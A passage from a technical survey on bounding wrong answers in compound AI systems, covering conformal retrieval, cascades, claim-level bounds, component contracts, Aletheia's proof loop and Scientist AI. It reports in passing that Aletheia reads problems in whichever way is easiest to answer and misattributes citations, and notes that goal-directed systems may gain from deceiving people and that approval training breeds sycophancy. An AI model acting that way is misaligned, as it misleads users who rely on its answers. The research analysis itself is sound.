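Every split of the budget gives a valid guarantee, but some splits give much larger answer sets. A small α_R lets in more passages, each with its own answers, while a small α_G keeps more answers per passage. Li and colleagues search for a good split with Bayesian optimisation. The program tries a split, counts the answers it produces on 300 questions, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next split. It then sets the final thresholds on 300 different questions, so the search can't bias them.

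The table shows the average number of distinct answers per set with GPT-3.5.

| Questions | 50% target | 80% target | 90% target | 90% target, split not optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 2.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| Natural Questions | 3.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 12.2 |
| TriviaQA | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| SQuAD | 3.6 | 6.2 | 12.6 | 14.1 |

Measured set coverage was usually above the target. The generator sometimes finds the right answer in a passage other than the marked one, and the union bound does not account for that.

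Sets this large are hard to use. When asked who played in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland, TRAQ returned five names, including the correct answer, James Mason, but also Lady Gaga and Judy Garland herself. A gate that releases an answer only when it is the only one in the set would abstain here, and probably on most questions at the 90% level.

The guarantee also requires that the marked passage is among the 20 retrieved and that at least one of the 30 answers generated from it is right. Li and colleagues tested only questions that met both conditions. If 80% of users' questions met them, a 90% guarantee would ensure a right answer for only 72% of all questions. Li and colleagues suggest adding "I do not know" to the set when the generator can't answer, which would let the guarantee cover more questions. They also graded leniently, accepting any answer with a modest word overlap with the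 reference.

### C-RAG: one bound for the whole system

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) treats the retriever and generator as a single system. It fixes the system's settings, such as the number of retrieved examples, runs calibration inputs through it, and scores each output's risk between 0 and 1. A standard formula then turns the average score into an upper bound on the true average risk. If the average on 1,000 inputs is 0.10, the true average is below about 0.12 with 90% confidence. The bound holds regardless of which part caused the errors, so no error budget has to be divided between them.

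In the C-RAG experiments, risk was 1 minus ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. The tasks included writing email subject lines and turning data into sentences. An answer with one wrong date can overlap almost perfectly with the right one, so these results don't bound factual errors. A developer could apply the same method to a right-or-wrong score. When the system produces several outputs, C-RAG counts only the best one, so the bound applies only if someone can pick out that output.

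Kang and colleagues also prove a bound for inputs that differ from the calibration data. They measure the difference by the Hellinger distance ρ, where

ρ² = 1 − Σ √(p_i q_i),

and p_i and q_i are the probabilities of input i before and after the change. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Let R be the average risk before the change and V its variance. With unlimited calibration data, the bound becomes

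R + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²)·√V.

For a right-or-wrong score, V is R(1 − R). An error rate of 10% then gives a bound of 20% at ρ = 0.1 and 33% at ρ = 0.2.

These distances are small. In the earlier example, the gate's questions changed from 80% history and 20% medical to equal numbers of each, and the share of questions with wrong answers rose from 10% to 17.5%. That change has a distance of about 0.23, for which the formula gives a bound of 37%. The bound is much higher than the actual share because it has to cover any change of that size, including one that mostly adds questions the system gets wrong.

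In the experiments, the bounds remained informative up to a distance of about 0.2. Kang and colleagues knew each distance because they created the shifts by reweighting test examples, but a developer would have to guess how far future questions will shift. The theorem is therefore much more useful for showing how quickly a guarantee weakens than as a substitute for fresh calibration data.

### One gate at the end of the pipeline

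A developer can bound the error of a whole assistant by placing a single abstention gate at the end. The developer freezes the retriever, generator and critic, runs graded questions through the pipeline, and sets one threshold on the final score. With conformal abstention and a limit of 5%, the assistant is expected to give wrong answers to at most 5% of all questions, assuming the graded questions and new ones are exchangeable.

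The gate alone provides this guarantee. Suppose one retriever helps the generator answer 80% of questions correctly and another only 40%. After calibration, both systems have the same 5% limit, but the second will usually withhold far more answers. The limit would hold even if the retriever returned random pages, because the gate would withhold nearly every answer. The components before the gate determine coverage, and none of them needs its own guarantee.

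*Taming Variability* (2025) describes a gate of this kind at a model's programming interface. The gate receives one score from a system it can't inspect, then releases the answer, abstains or passes the question on. Calibration makes such a gate trustworthy. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that heuristic rules for abstaining missed the user's risk target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

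A final gate does little to locate a fault. If its error rate rises, the cause could be a stale index, a changed prompt or a weaker critic. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VERITRAIL*, argue that checking the final output of a process with several generation steps is necessary but not sufficient. Developers also need to trace where the unsupported content probably entered.

### Comparing a divided budget with a single check

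*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on a cascade, which tries a cheap model first and passes the question to a larger one if confidence is too low. The paper's method, CompCRC, divides the error budget among three models.

The shares are measured over all questions, so a model that gives two wrong answers in 100 questions uses 2 percentage points of the budget, however few answers it accepts. At most one model's answer is accepted per question, so these contributions add up exactly to the total, without the looseness of the union bound.

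For each model, the developer runs the entire frozen cascade on a separate set of n certification questions and counts the wrong answers, m, accepted at that model's stage. The model passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is within its share of the error budget. If all three models pass, the developer deploys the cascade; otherwise, the developer uses a fallback chosen in advance. If the new and certification questions are exchangeable, the expected fraction of questions with a wrong accepted answer stays within the total budget.

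The comparison used Llama-3.2-3B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-14B with an error budget of 45%, which is far too high for an assistant meant to guarantee few errors. In the table, the "single check" certifies only the total error and uses one threshold for all three models. Cost is relative to an ordinary cascade with no guarantee.

| Questions | CompCRC: wrong | Cost | Single check: wrong | Cost | GLM-4-9B alone: wrong | Cost |
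|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 16.7% | 1.29 | 18.0% | 1.20 | 15.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.7% | 1.11 | 25.3% | 1.12 | 13.3% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 35.0% | 1.11 | 37.0% | 1.59 | 30.7% | 1.07 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that CompCRC made fewer errors than the single check, but the differences were only four, five and six questions out of 300 on the three test sets. The two systems also used different thresholds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the budget. The middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper than either cascade on all three sets.

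In the MMLU results, the accepted error rate was about 40% for the certification questions but 17% for the test questions, a gap far too large to be chance. The two sets evidently differed in difficulty, so exchangeability failed. The error stayed within budget because the test questions were easier.

A single check on the total error is tighter in principle because one part can use budget that another leaves unused. On GSM8K with a budget of 25%, the three contributions added up to about 18%, but the cascade failed because the last model's figure was 3.12%, above its share of 3.07%. With one fewer wrong answer, the cascade would have passed. A check on the total would very probably have approved it as it was.

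Separate shares do show where a failure occurred. On MMLU with a budget of 30%, the first model used 1.95 times its share and the second 2.62 times, while the third used only 14% of its share. But a developer can record how much each model contributes to the error without setting a release condition for each one. A single release condition can then provide the guarantee, while the separate measurements help with repairs.

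A divided budget can also reduce the work of recalibration, if the parts are separate enough. TRAQ calibrates its generator with the marked passages, so a developer who replaces the retriever needs new data only for the retriever's threshold, as long as the new retriever still finds those passages. In a cascade, changing the first model changes which questions reach the others, so all of them must be recertified. A single final gate must be recalibrated after any change that affects its score or the answers.

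CompCRC's guarantee does not cover every answer that users receive. If all three models reject a question, the cascade returns whichever answer had the highest confidence, and that answer does not count as an error even if it is wrong. All three models rejected only three of the 300 GSM8K questions and none from the other two sets. Wrong answers from the fallback that replaces a failed cascade do not count as errors either. An assistant meant to be truthful could avoid these uncounted errors by replying "I don't know" in both cases.

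### CGRiC: a budget for the claims in an answer

*CGRiC* (ICML 2026) divides an error budget among the claims in one answer. The system splits the answer into claims, graphs which claims depend on which others, and bounds each claim's risk. It combines these into a bound on the chance that any false claim passes undetected. If that bound is too high, the system repairs the risky claims and keeps the rest.

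Suppose an answer about a bridge has four claims and the target for total risk is 10%. The opening date has a risk of 1%, the designer's name 2%, and the construction cost 8%. The fourth claim, that the bridge was ten years old during a flood, follows from the opening date. It adds a risk of 0.5% if that date is right. If the date is wrong, the error is already counted in the first claim's 1%. The total is 11.5%, so a system that treated the answer as a single unit would withhold all of it. A local repair could replace the exact cost with "more than planned". If that reduced the claim's risk to 2%, the total would be 5.5% and the system could release the answer.

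CGRiC met its risk targets across question answering, summarisation and reasoning tasks, and abstained 31% less often than methods that treat the answer as a unit. If one of those methods declined 30 of 100 questions, a 31% reduction would lower that to about 21.

The composed bound depends on the quality of the claim bounds. CGRiC computes them from information-lift statistics, which measure roughly how much more probability the model assigns to a text with the full prompt than with a stripped-down one. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (2025) uses the same kind of statistic and assumes a particular limit on how often extreme values occur. This assumption passed a statistical test in 85% of combinations of dataset and model. In the other 15%, a bound based on it would be doubtful. Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption either, since the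 test may miss a small violation.

Splitting an answer into claims can also go wrong. If the system overlooks a claim, that claim gets no bound, and if it misses a dependency, a repair may leave behind a conclusion that no longer follows. CGRiC includes terms for extraction errors and for a fallible verifier, but someone has to estimate them from graded examples. Repairs add risk too because, as with any critic that lets a generator try again, each new wording gives a false claim another chance to pass. The bound therefore has to cover the whole sequence of repairs.

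CGRiC tightens its bound where tests support conditional independence between claims. The gain is small when the budget is small. For 20 claims with an error budget of 0.5% each, independence lowers the bound from 10% to 9.5%, which hardly justifies relying on an assumption that would fail if the claims shared a bad source.

### When a filter changes what the next part sees

A component's measured error rate may not hold once an earlier component changes which inputs reach it. Suppose a large model answers 1,000 questions and gets 2% of the 800 easy ones and 20% of the 200 hard ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 5.6%. The developer then puts a small model in front of it to answer all the easy questions, so the large model receives only the hard ones and gets 20% of them wrong. A budget based on the 5.6% rate would allow for about 11 errors in those 200 questions, but there will be about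 40.

The large model has not become worse, and each measurement was correct when the developer made it. The same happens when one critic removes obvious errors before a second sees the answers, or when a reranker changes which passages reach a conformal filter.

CompCRC avoids this mistake by running every certification question through the whole cascade, so the questions that reach the later models are selected the same way as in use. As with any bound, the developer has to fix the thresholds before looking at the certification data.

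Confidence scores from different models can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose one model gives a 70% probability that a bridge opened before 1920, and another gives a 40% probability that it opened in 1920 or later. Each model may be consistent across its own answers, but the combined probabilities add up to 110%. *Bounding Compositional Incoherence in Foundation Models* checked 1,876 groups of linked judgements from four language models and found that between 33% and 94% of the groups were inconsistent, depending on how the judgements were related. The system can adjust the probabilities to the nearest consistent set, but they may still be wrong.

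### When a change at a boundary voids the bound

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a retrieval system whose F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.59. The problem went unnoticed for 11 days because every component kept passing its own health check. A rebuild of the search index had changed how the system normalised its embeddings. This shifted the similarity scores, so the retriever passed many irrelevant documents to the generator, which wrote confident wrong answers.

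Normalising an embedding usually means scaling it to length 1. Suppose a retriever keeps passages with an inner product above 0.7. With normalised embeddings, a barely relevant passage might score 0.4, and the retriever would drop it. If rebuilding the index left that passage's embedding with length 2, the passage would score 0.8 and the retriever would keep it. Checks on speed and crashes would miss this error, because the index would still return results quickly and the generator would still write fluent text.

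Such a change would void the guarantee whether the developer divides the error budget or uses a single final gate. TRAQ's retriever threshold is a fixed inner product, so if scores fell, the right passage could drop out of the set, and if they rose, many irrelevant passages would get in. A final gate might withhold more answers if its score reflected the poor documents. But the developer calibrated the gate on a different pipeline, and wrong answers could still pass its threshold if the generator was confident in them.

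Regular tests of the whole system would have exposed the fault sooner. If F1 is an average over questions, a sample of 100 graded questions has a standard error of at most 0.05, so a fall of 0.23 would be clear on the first day. Developers can also record the version of every part when they calibrate and treat the guarantee as expired when any part changes.

The case comes from a collection of 150 incidents in open-source projects and anonymised companies. Paul and Nandy conclude that compound systems fail "at boundaries between components, not within them", which is too strong, since their own categories include failures of retrieval and generation. They also report that typed interfaces, which require data to have a declared format, reduced boundary failures by 92%, and that semantic validators, which check whether the content makes sense, caught 81% of silent degradation between components.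 Typed interfaces wouldn't necessarily have helped in the 11-day case, because an embedding of the wrong length is still a valid list of numbers.

### Contracts between components

Software engineers use contracts to specify what each component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. A generator's contract might guarantee a correct answer if one of the retrieved passages settles the question. The retriever's contract then has to guarantee that the passages include one that does.

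For learned components, a contract holds only with some probability. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, defines this as the probability that a run satisfies "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee". A run in which the assumption fails also satisfies the contract, so the probability is easy to misread. Suppose the retriever finds a suitable passage for half of all questions, and the generator is right 90% of the time when it has one. The generator's contract holds in 95% of runs, but the contracts support only a 45% chance of a right answer. A developer needs to know both how often the assumption holds and how reliable the component is when it does.

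Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose chains of such contracts for language-model agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. One layer checks a plan against the user's instructions and policies, another checks whether the surroundings are within the conditions the system is certified for, and a third controls the movements. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If each guarantee holds with probability 95%, the union bound gives a probability of at least 85% that all three hold. If 95% is instead each layer's success rate when the earlier ones have succeeded, multiplying the rates gives 85.7%.

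This is a position paper that sketches a design. Its open problems include estimating the probabilities from runs that aren't independent and keeping the contracts valid as conditions drift. These are also the main obstacles for an assistant that answers questions.

Other recent work has made more progress on contracts for actions, which a program can check. *Soteria* (2026) gives each tool a condition on its inputs and another on its results, and adds rules for the order of calls, such as requiring an agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes an agent that may issue refunds only within an authorised limit. Its contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid information about authorisation. If the service supplies the wrong limit, the agent can satisfy its contract and still refund too much.

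*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves that guarantees for separate modules extend to the whole system under certain conditions. One is that the proof for a tool that acts on one module must also cover what happens to the others while they wait. Such a condition matters because an operation on one part can change what another part receives, as the index rebuild did.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds rules for what an agent should do after a violation. According to Bensalem and colleagues, the contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session that systems without contracts missed. Independent confirmation would be valuable because Bhardwaj is the only author, has a patent pending, and makes the code and tests available subject to legal clearance.

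Contracts for answers are less developed. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, rebuilt a question-answering system about five Korean corporate groups so that code, instead of prompts, restricts its sources and enforces the format of its answers. This makes answers easier to trace and audit, but a well-formed answer from a permitted source can still be wrong. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025) acknowledges that a language model can satisfy a contract about meaning only with some probability. Someone has to estimate that probability by grading answers, as for a gate.

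TRAQ is the clearest case of contracts that lead to a numerical bound on answers, although the paper doesn't call them contracts. Its retriever is guaranteed to keep the relevant passage with a stated probability, its generator's guarantee depends on having that passage, and the two error rates add up to a bound on the error rate of the final answer set. The result came from preselected questions, with sets of about six to thirteen answers at the 90% level. Work on newer contracts has shown that programs can enforce rules about actions, formats and sources, but these contracts are far from providing a useful bound on wrong answers.

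They could still protect such a bound from careless changes. A retriever's contract could require every embedding to have length 1 and name the model that produced it. A short program can test both conditions whenever someone rebuilds the index, and could make the assistant abstain until both are met.

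## Complete designs and where each places its guarantees

For each of the five designs below, we ask which part proposes an answer, which part can block it, what kind of guarantee results and what anyone has measured. We need these details because a list of an assistant's safeguards doesn't show which of them, if any, keep wrong answers rare. Developers have built and tested two of the designs, and the other three are proposals.

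### An instruction to abstain, with a gate behind it

One of the simplest compound designs puts a gate behind a model that already has instructions to abstain. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a "composite" system of this kind. The prompt tells the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. If the model answers anyway, the gate computes a support deficit,

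S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3,

and blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. A is the share of three sampled responses that agree with the majority. P measures how well the answer keeps its meaning when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied documents.

Hintsanen tried the system with three OpenAI models on 50 questions. Ten were answerable from the supplied text. On the other 40 the right response was to abstain, usually because the text lacked the answer or two sources contradicted each other. The composite system was right on 96% to 98% of questions, counting correct abstentions, and it hallucinated on 0% to 4%.

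These results are weak evidence for the gate. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, the instruction alone also reached 98% accuracy and 0% hallucination. With the older GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate cut hallucination from 6% to 4%, a difference of one question. The gate without the instruction let through hallucinations on 18% to 24% of questions. With GPT-4o-mini it scored 80%, the same as a system that abstains on everything.

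Most of the gate's failures involved conflicting sources. The model picked one source and consistently repeated its answer in words from the document, so A, P and C all stayed fairly high. The gate missed 70% of these cases with the two newer models.

In a second test, Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, with no documents. Any answer, even a true one, counted as a hallucination. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 questions with the instruction alone and on all 100 with the gate. Hintsanen concludes that the gate provides a minimum level of abstention that doesn't depend on the model's ability. But without documents C is zero, so even when all three samples agree, an answer needs a P of at least 0.35 to pass. The gate therefore comes close to a rule against answering without documents. That may suit a company help desk, but it would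 withhold many true answers from users of a general assistant.

GPT-4o-mini released two answers in this test with the composite system and none with the instruction alone. This could not happen if both were applied to the same outputs, because the composite blocks everything the instruction blocks. The difference probably comes from random variation between runs, which could also explain the one-question gain with GPT-3.5-turbo.

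The hallucination rates are also shares of all questions. In the first test, the composite system with GPT-3.5-turbo released 11 answers, two of them wrong, for a selective risk of 18%. With GPT-4o-mini it released nine answers, all correct. Even if those nine were a random sample of the answers users would receive, the 95% upper bound on selective risk would be 28%. Hintsanen presents the experiment as a proof of concept and doesn't offer a bound.

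### Aletheia's generate, verify and revise loop

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for research mathematics. A generator writes a proof in ordinary language and a verifier reads it. If the verifier approves, the system releases the proof. Proofs that need minor fixes go to a reviser and then back for another check (Google DeepMind, 2026). The loop runs until the verifier approves a proof or the attempts reach a preset limit. If they reach the limit, Aletheia returns no solution.

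All three parts call a Gemini model and none uses a proof assistant, so the verifier is a critic that may share the generator's errors. Feng and colleagues found that separating the finished proof from the reasoning that produced it still helps the model notice flaws it had overlooked. They suggest that the model may have missed these flaws because training rewards bluffing, or because a long train of thought lends misleading support to a wrong conclusion.

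Human experts graded the released solutions on four sets of problems. The third set, FirstProof, consists of ten results that mathematicians had proved in their own research but not yet published. The DeepMind team ran Aletheia on it twice, with different base models.

| Problems | Aletheia returned a solution | Released solutions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced (olympiad level) | 29 of 30 | 96% |
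| FutureMath Basic (doctoral exercises) | under 60% | over 82% |
| FirstProof, first run | 6 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| FirstProof, second run | 6 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Erdős problems listed as open | 212 of 700 | 63 of the 200 that experts could grade |

The same design thus had a selective risk of about 4% on olympiad problems and 68.5% on problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The weaker base model used on the Erdős problems explains some of the gap. We would expect the rest from any critic when the generator is rarely right. Aletheia's verifier can block an answer, but it does not bound the error.

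The selective risk on the Erdős problems is even higher if a solution also has to address the question Erdős meant. Only 13 of the 200 graded answers did so correctly, which makes the failure rate 93.5%. Another 50 proofs were valid but relied on a reading that often made the problem trivial. Feng and colleagues say that Aletheia tends to interpret a question in whichever way is easiest to answer. Valid proofs of the wrong statement are a familiar problem with proof assistants, but here they occur without any translation into a formal language.

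Of the 13 successes, five were existing solutions that Aletheia found in the literature, and four were solutions it produced that others had already published. The remaining four were new as far as the team could tell, though two of them solved only part of a problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the count includes literature searches and some of the 700 problems were not really open.

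*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives a headline figure of six problems solved out of ten, which combines the two runs. Both runs released solutions to the same six problems, and the team used its own expertise to choose the better solution to each. Either run alone would have given a user one or two wrong proofs among the six. On one problem, only five of seven experts accepted the chosen solution. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers didn't enforce rules or grade solutions in this first round, so the DeepMind team had to arrange its own grading.

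Gemini checked solutions again after Aletheia's own verifier, and this second critic was useful but limited. It blocked the second run's wrong solution to a seventh problem. It also found fixable faults in the first run's proof for problem 7 and released a revised version. Experts judged that version critically flawed because it used a property of the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, without a finiteness condition it requires. The official comments on the problem warn against this mistake.

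Models without web search sometimes invented entire papers. After training to use search, the model mostly cited real papers but still made a subtler error, sometimes attributing results to papers that don't contain them. In one example, it cited a real 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" that doesn't appear in it.

To test whether the loop helps, Feng and colleagues gave the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved to Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system with the same base model. It solved eight, using about twice as much computing per problem. The comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems Aletheia solved, and Deep Think might have solved others. The benchmark results are better evidence. Aletheia did better than Deep Think there at every level of computing they tested.

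### A blueprint built from layers

Aletheia depends on a critic's judgement. *A Speculative Neurosymbolic Blueprint for Truthful, Scientific, and Abstaining Machines* (2026), a single-author article on the sgeos blog, proposes to put fixed rules around every such judgement. The author argues that a language model can't certify its own compliance and should only make proposals. The article cites published research for the individual parts but calls the combination a hypothesis, and nobody has tested the whole design.

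The question about Soviet stamps shows how the layers would work. The generator first produces a structured claim instead of prose, with the figure, a label such as "fact", "inference" or "hypothesis", a pointer to a source, and a confidence. The next layer fetches the source again and checks whether it supports the figure. The Wikipedia page doesn't, so the claim loses the label "fact".

Several critics then try to refute what remains. The blueprint suggests three to five small models, each trained to find one kind of fault, such as poor logic or missing evidence. Training rewards them for successful refutations and never shows them whether users liked an answer. This is meant to prevent sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, which the blueprint attributes to training on human approval.

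A controller written in ordinary code runs these steps in order. It can release the answer as warranted, release it with stated uncertainty, abstain for lack of evidence, or ask the user to restate the question. It has no option to give a best guess anyway. For the stamps, it would abstain. The controller bases its decision partly on a calibrated confidence score, with conformal prediction where the developer needs a stronger guarantee. A final program checks rules, such as that every "fact" must have a source. The author also hopes for tools that compare the model's reports about itself with its internal state, but doubts that these are achievable yet.

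The controller's code can guarantee that every answer goes through every check, but not that the checks give the right result, because language models still decide whether a page supports a claim and whether an objection succeeds. If a source is wrong, the system gives a wrong answer with a citation, which the author considers more dangerous than an obvious guess. Only the calibrated gate could provide a bound on wrong answers, and only for questions like those in the calibration sample.

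The controller also requires empirical claims to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute them. This standard comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Applied strictly, it would block some well-supported answers. "Some swans are black" is true, and one black swan proves it, but no number of white swans could refute it. A usable controller would also have to accept claims that evidence can confirm but not refute.

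According to the author, theorem provers such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which generates proofs for Lean to check, already have nearly this structure. They report failure when the search finds no proof. Most questions in ordinary language have no such checker. The author says the whole design depends on extending verification to these questions, and that this problem is unsolved.

### Scientist AI

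Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues start instead from what the model learns to predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that even careful calibration doesn't prevent false or deceptive answers. A model trained on text learns what people are likely to write. Suppose 70% of the pages that date a certain battle repeat the same wrong year. A perfectly calibrated predictor of text gives that year a probability of 70%, regardless of the evidence for the true date.

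The proposed Scientist AI combines a world model, which generates causal theories to explain observations, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Both should ideally be Bayesian, meaning they start from prior probabilities and revise them correctly as evidence arrives. Neither should have goals of its own, because a system with goals may benefit from deceiving people.

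The research organisation LawZero has since developed a more detailed version, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Before training, a program converts the source texts into statements and separates claims from facts. "This website states that the bridge opened in 1921" records something a person wrote, while "The bridge opened in 1921" is a hypothesis that may be true or false. The program may record a statement as an observed fact only in limited cases, such as a direct measurement, an executed computation or a proven result.

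A model called the Predictor then estimates the probability of any hypothesis. It can do this directly or with the help of an Explainer, which proposes other hypotheses that bear on the question. Suppose five websites say that the bridge opened in 1921 and two say 1912. The Explainer might propose that the five websites copied the same misprint. If the Predictor considers that 80% likely, and gives 1912 a probability of 90% if it is true and 20% if it is false, the probability of 1912 is

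0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

A majority vote among the websites would have chosen 1921. The system can also show the user the hypotheses behind its estimate.

Ordinary code around the Predictor decides what to release. It includes a guardrail, which asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if the system gives the answer (h₁) and if it abstains (h₀). The guardrail blocks the answer when

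ln(h₁/(1 − h₁)) − ln(h₀/(1 − h₀)) > α,

where α is a threshold. If answering would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3. This rule blocks dangerous answers, not doubtful ones. To make the system say "I don't know" when it is unsure, a developer would need a second threshold on the probability that the answer is true.

These probabilities are trustworthy only if several demanding conditions hold. The method for separating claims from facts must work, but Bengio and colleagues list requirements for it without providing a finished algorithm. The observations must not have been selected to mislead the system. The prior, the data and the computing power must all be good enough. Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. That rules out training on users' approval, and it is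 meant to leave the Predictor with no incentive to favor any outcome.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions about the training process, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They argue that serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If harm required 20 underestimates, each with an independent 10% chance of arising by accident, the probability of all 20 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰. A single shared cause could make that outcome far more likely, so their argument depends on training having no tendency to produce such a cause.

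This guarantee doesn't limit how often the Predictor is wrong. Bengio and colleagues exclude from it deliberate misuse and honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. They use "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong. If every surviving record of the bridge contained the misprint, the Predictor could give 1921 a high probability without violating any of the theorem's conditions. A developer who wanted to promise few errors would still have to grade a sample of the system's answers. The paper is a theoretical argument, so we don't know how accurate such a system would be or how often it would abstain.

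### Guaranteed Safe AI

Bengio also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of designs that aim for quantitative guarantees about an AI system's behavior. These designs divide the guarantee among three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

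The planning systems of Kambhampati and colleagues are a small example. The formal description of how blocks move is the world model, the required arrangement of blocks is the specification, and VAL is the verifier.

The main criticism, made by Andrew Dickson in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that a proof applies only to a mathematical description, and nobody can describe the physical world precisely enough to get strong guarantees about the most serious risks. Even with a perfect description, someone would need precise data about the starting conditions. Specifications have a similar weakness, because someone has to define a word such as "harm" mathematically before a program can check for it.

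Supporters can reply that the world model can be probabilistic rather than exact, so that the verifier bounds the chance of a bad outcome, and that it can err on the side of caution. A developer can also begin with narrow tasks for which good models exist. These replies are convincing for a machine in a factory, where engineers already have such models. They help less with an assistant that answers questions about anything. To prove that a figure for Soviet stamp production is true, the world model would have to contain that figure, in which case the assistant could look it up.

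### Cost, delay and too many refusals

All of these designs use more computing than a single model call. Hintsanen's gate needs three samples and at least one answer to a reworded question. The blueprint's suggested model sizes allow a rough estimate. Its generator uses about 14 billion parameters for each word fragment. Three to five critics with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, plus a 7-billion-parameter model that scores the reasoning steps, would add 28 to 47 billion. One round of checking would use two to three times as much computing as writing the answer, and three rounds of writing and checking would use about 9 to 13 times as much as a single unchecked answer. The blueprint accepts this extra computing for the sake of rigour.

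How long mechanical checking takes depends greatly on whether someone has already put the question into formal language. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a group of language-model agents that proved 4,257 lemmas in Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs. The proof assistant Coq checked each attempt, and when it rejected one, another agent used the error message to repair the proof. The run took about 380 hours of model time, or just over five minutes per lemma, with no human help after the start. Archon, by comparison, spent 80 hours on a single result, but that included translating it into Lean.

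Expert time can cost more than computing. Aletheia worked through the 700 Erdős problems in about a week in December 2025. A team of mathematicians then needed until 21 December to narrow down the 212 candidates, before specialists began their careful review. A better critic that withheld most of the 137 flawed solutions could have saved much of that work. A compound system may therefore take longer per question and still save time overall if someone would otherwise check the answers by hand. The extra delay is harder to justify for a quick question about a recipe, because nobody would check that answer by hand.

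Excessive abstention is a more serious objection. The blueprint predicts that the system will decline or question a large fraction of ordinary requests, and warns that an aggressive critic with a strict controller could decline almost everything. The risk grows with each part that can block an answer, because false rejections accumulate.

The usual reply is that some users prefer fewer and better answers. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians do, because they have little time to check proofs. That is plausible for research mathematics, where a false proof can waste days, but it doesn't justify using the same setting everywhere. A developer can set one final threshold to suit the use and let the critics contribute to the score without letting each one block an answer on its own. The system can also give an uncertain answer and state the uncertainty, as both the blueprint and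 Scientist AI allow.

### A different core, or better training

Some researchers think these designs are built around the wrong kind of model. The blueprint cites Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for a system that learns a model of the world by predicting abstract representations of what comes next, rather than predicting words as a language model does. If LeCun is right, adding checkers to a language model addresses its errors but not their underlying cause.

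Language models have since produced results that count against the strongest form of this view. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model can therefore do some difficult reasoning, but LeCun's objection may still hold for reliability, since one success doesn't show how often the model is wrong.

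But a system with a different core would still need a gate. A learned model of the world can be mistaken too, and a more accurate generator would mainly raise coverage at the same error limit.

The opposite objection is that language models will improve until the separate parts become unnecessary. Hintsanen's results fit this view, since the gate made no difference with the two newer models. Gemini Deep Think's progress fits it too. Feng and colleagues report that the January 2026 version needed about a hundredth of the compute of the July 2025 version to reach the same score on olympiad problems.

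But better models haven't yet made the loops useless. Aletheia improved on Deep Think with the same base model. Ju and colleagues also cite a system that checked and refined proofs written by models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. It solved five of the six 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, far more than the same models solved on their own. These comparisons are already dated, and a newer model may do the same checking before it gives its first answer.

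Critics and revision loops seem the most likely parts to be absorbed into the model, because they mostly use abilities it already has. Retrieval is harder to absorb, because a model trained in January can't know the refund policy a company adopts in June. A proof assistant, unlike a better generator, also gives readers a verdict they can trust without trusting the model.

### The designs side by side

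The table adds three systems from earlier sections whose guarantees are more definite. "None" means that the design provides no bound on wrong answers.

| Design | What proposes | What can block | Guarantee | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
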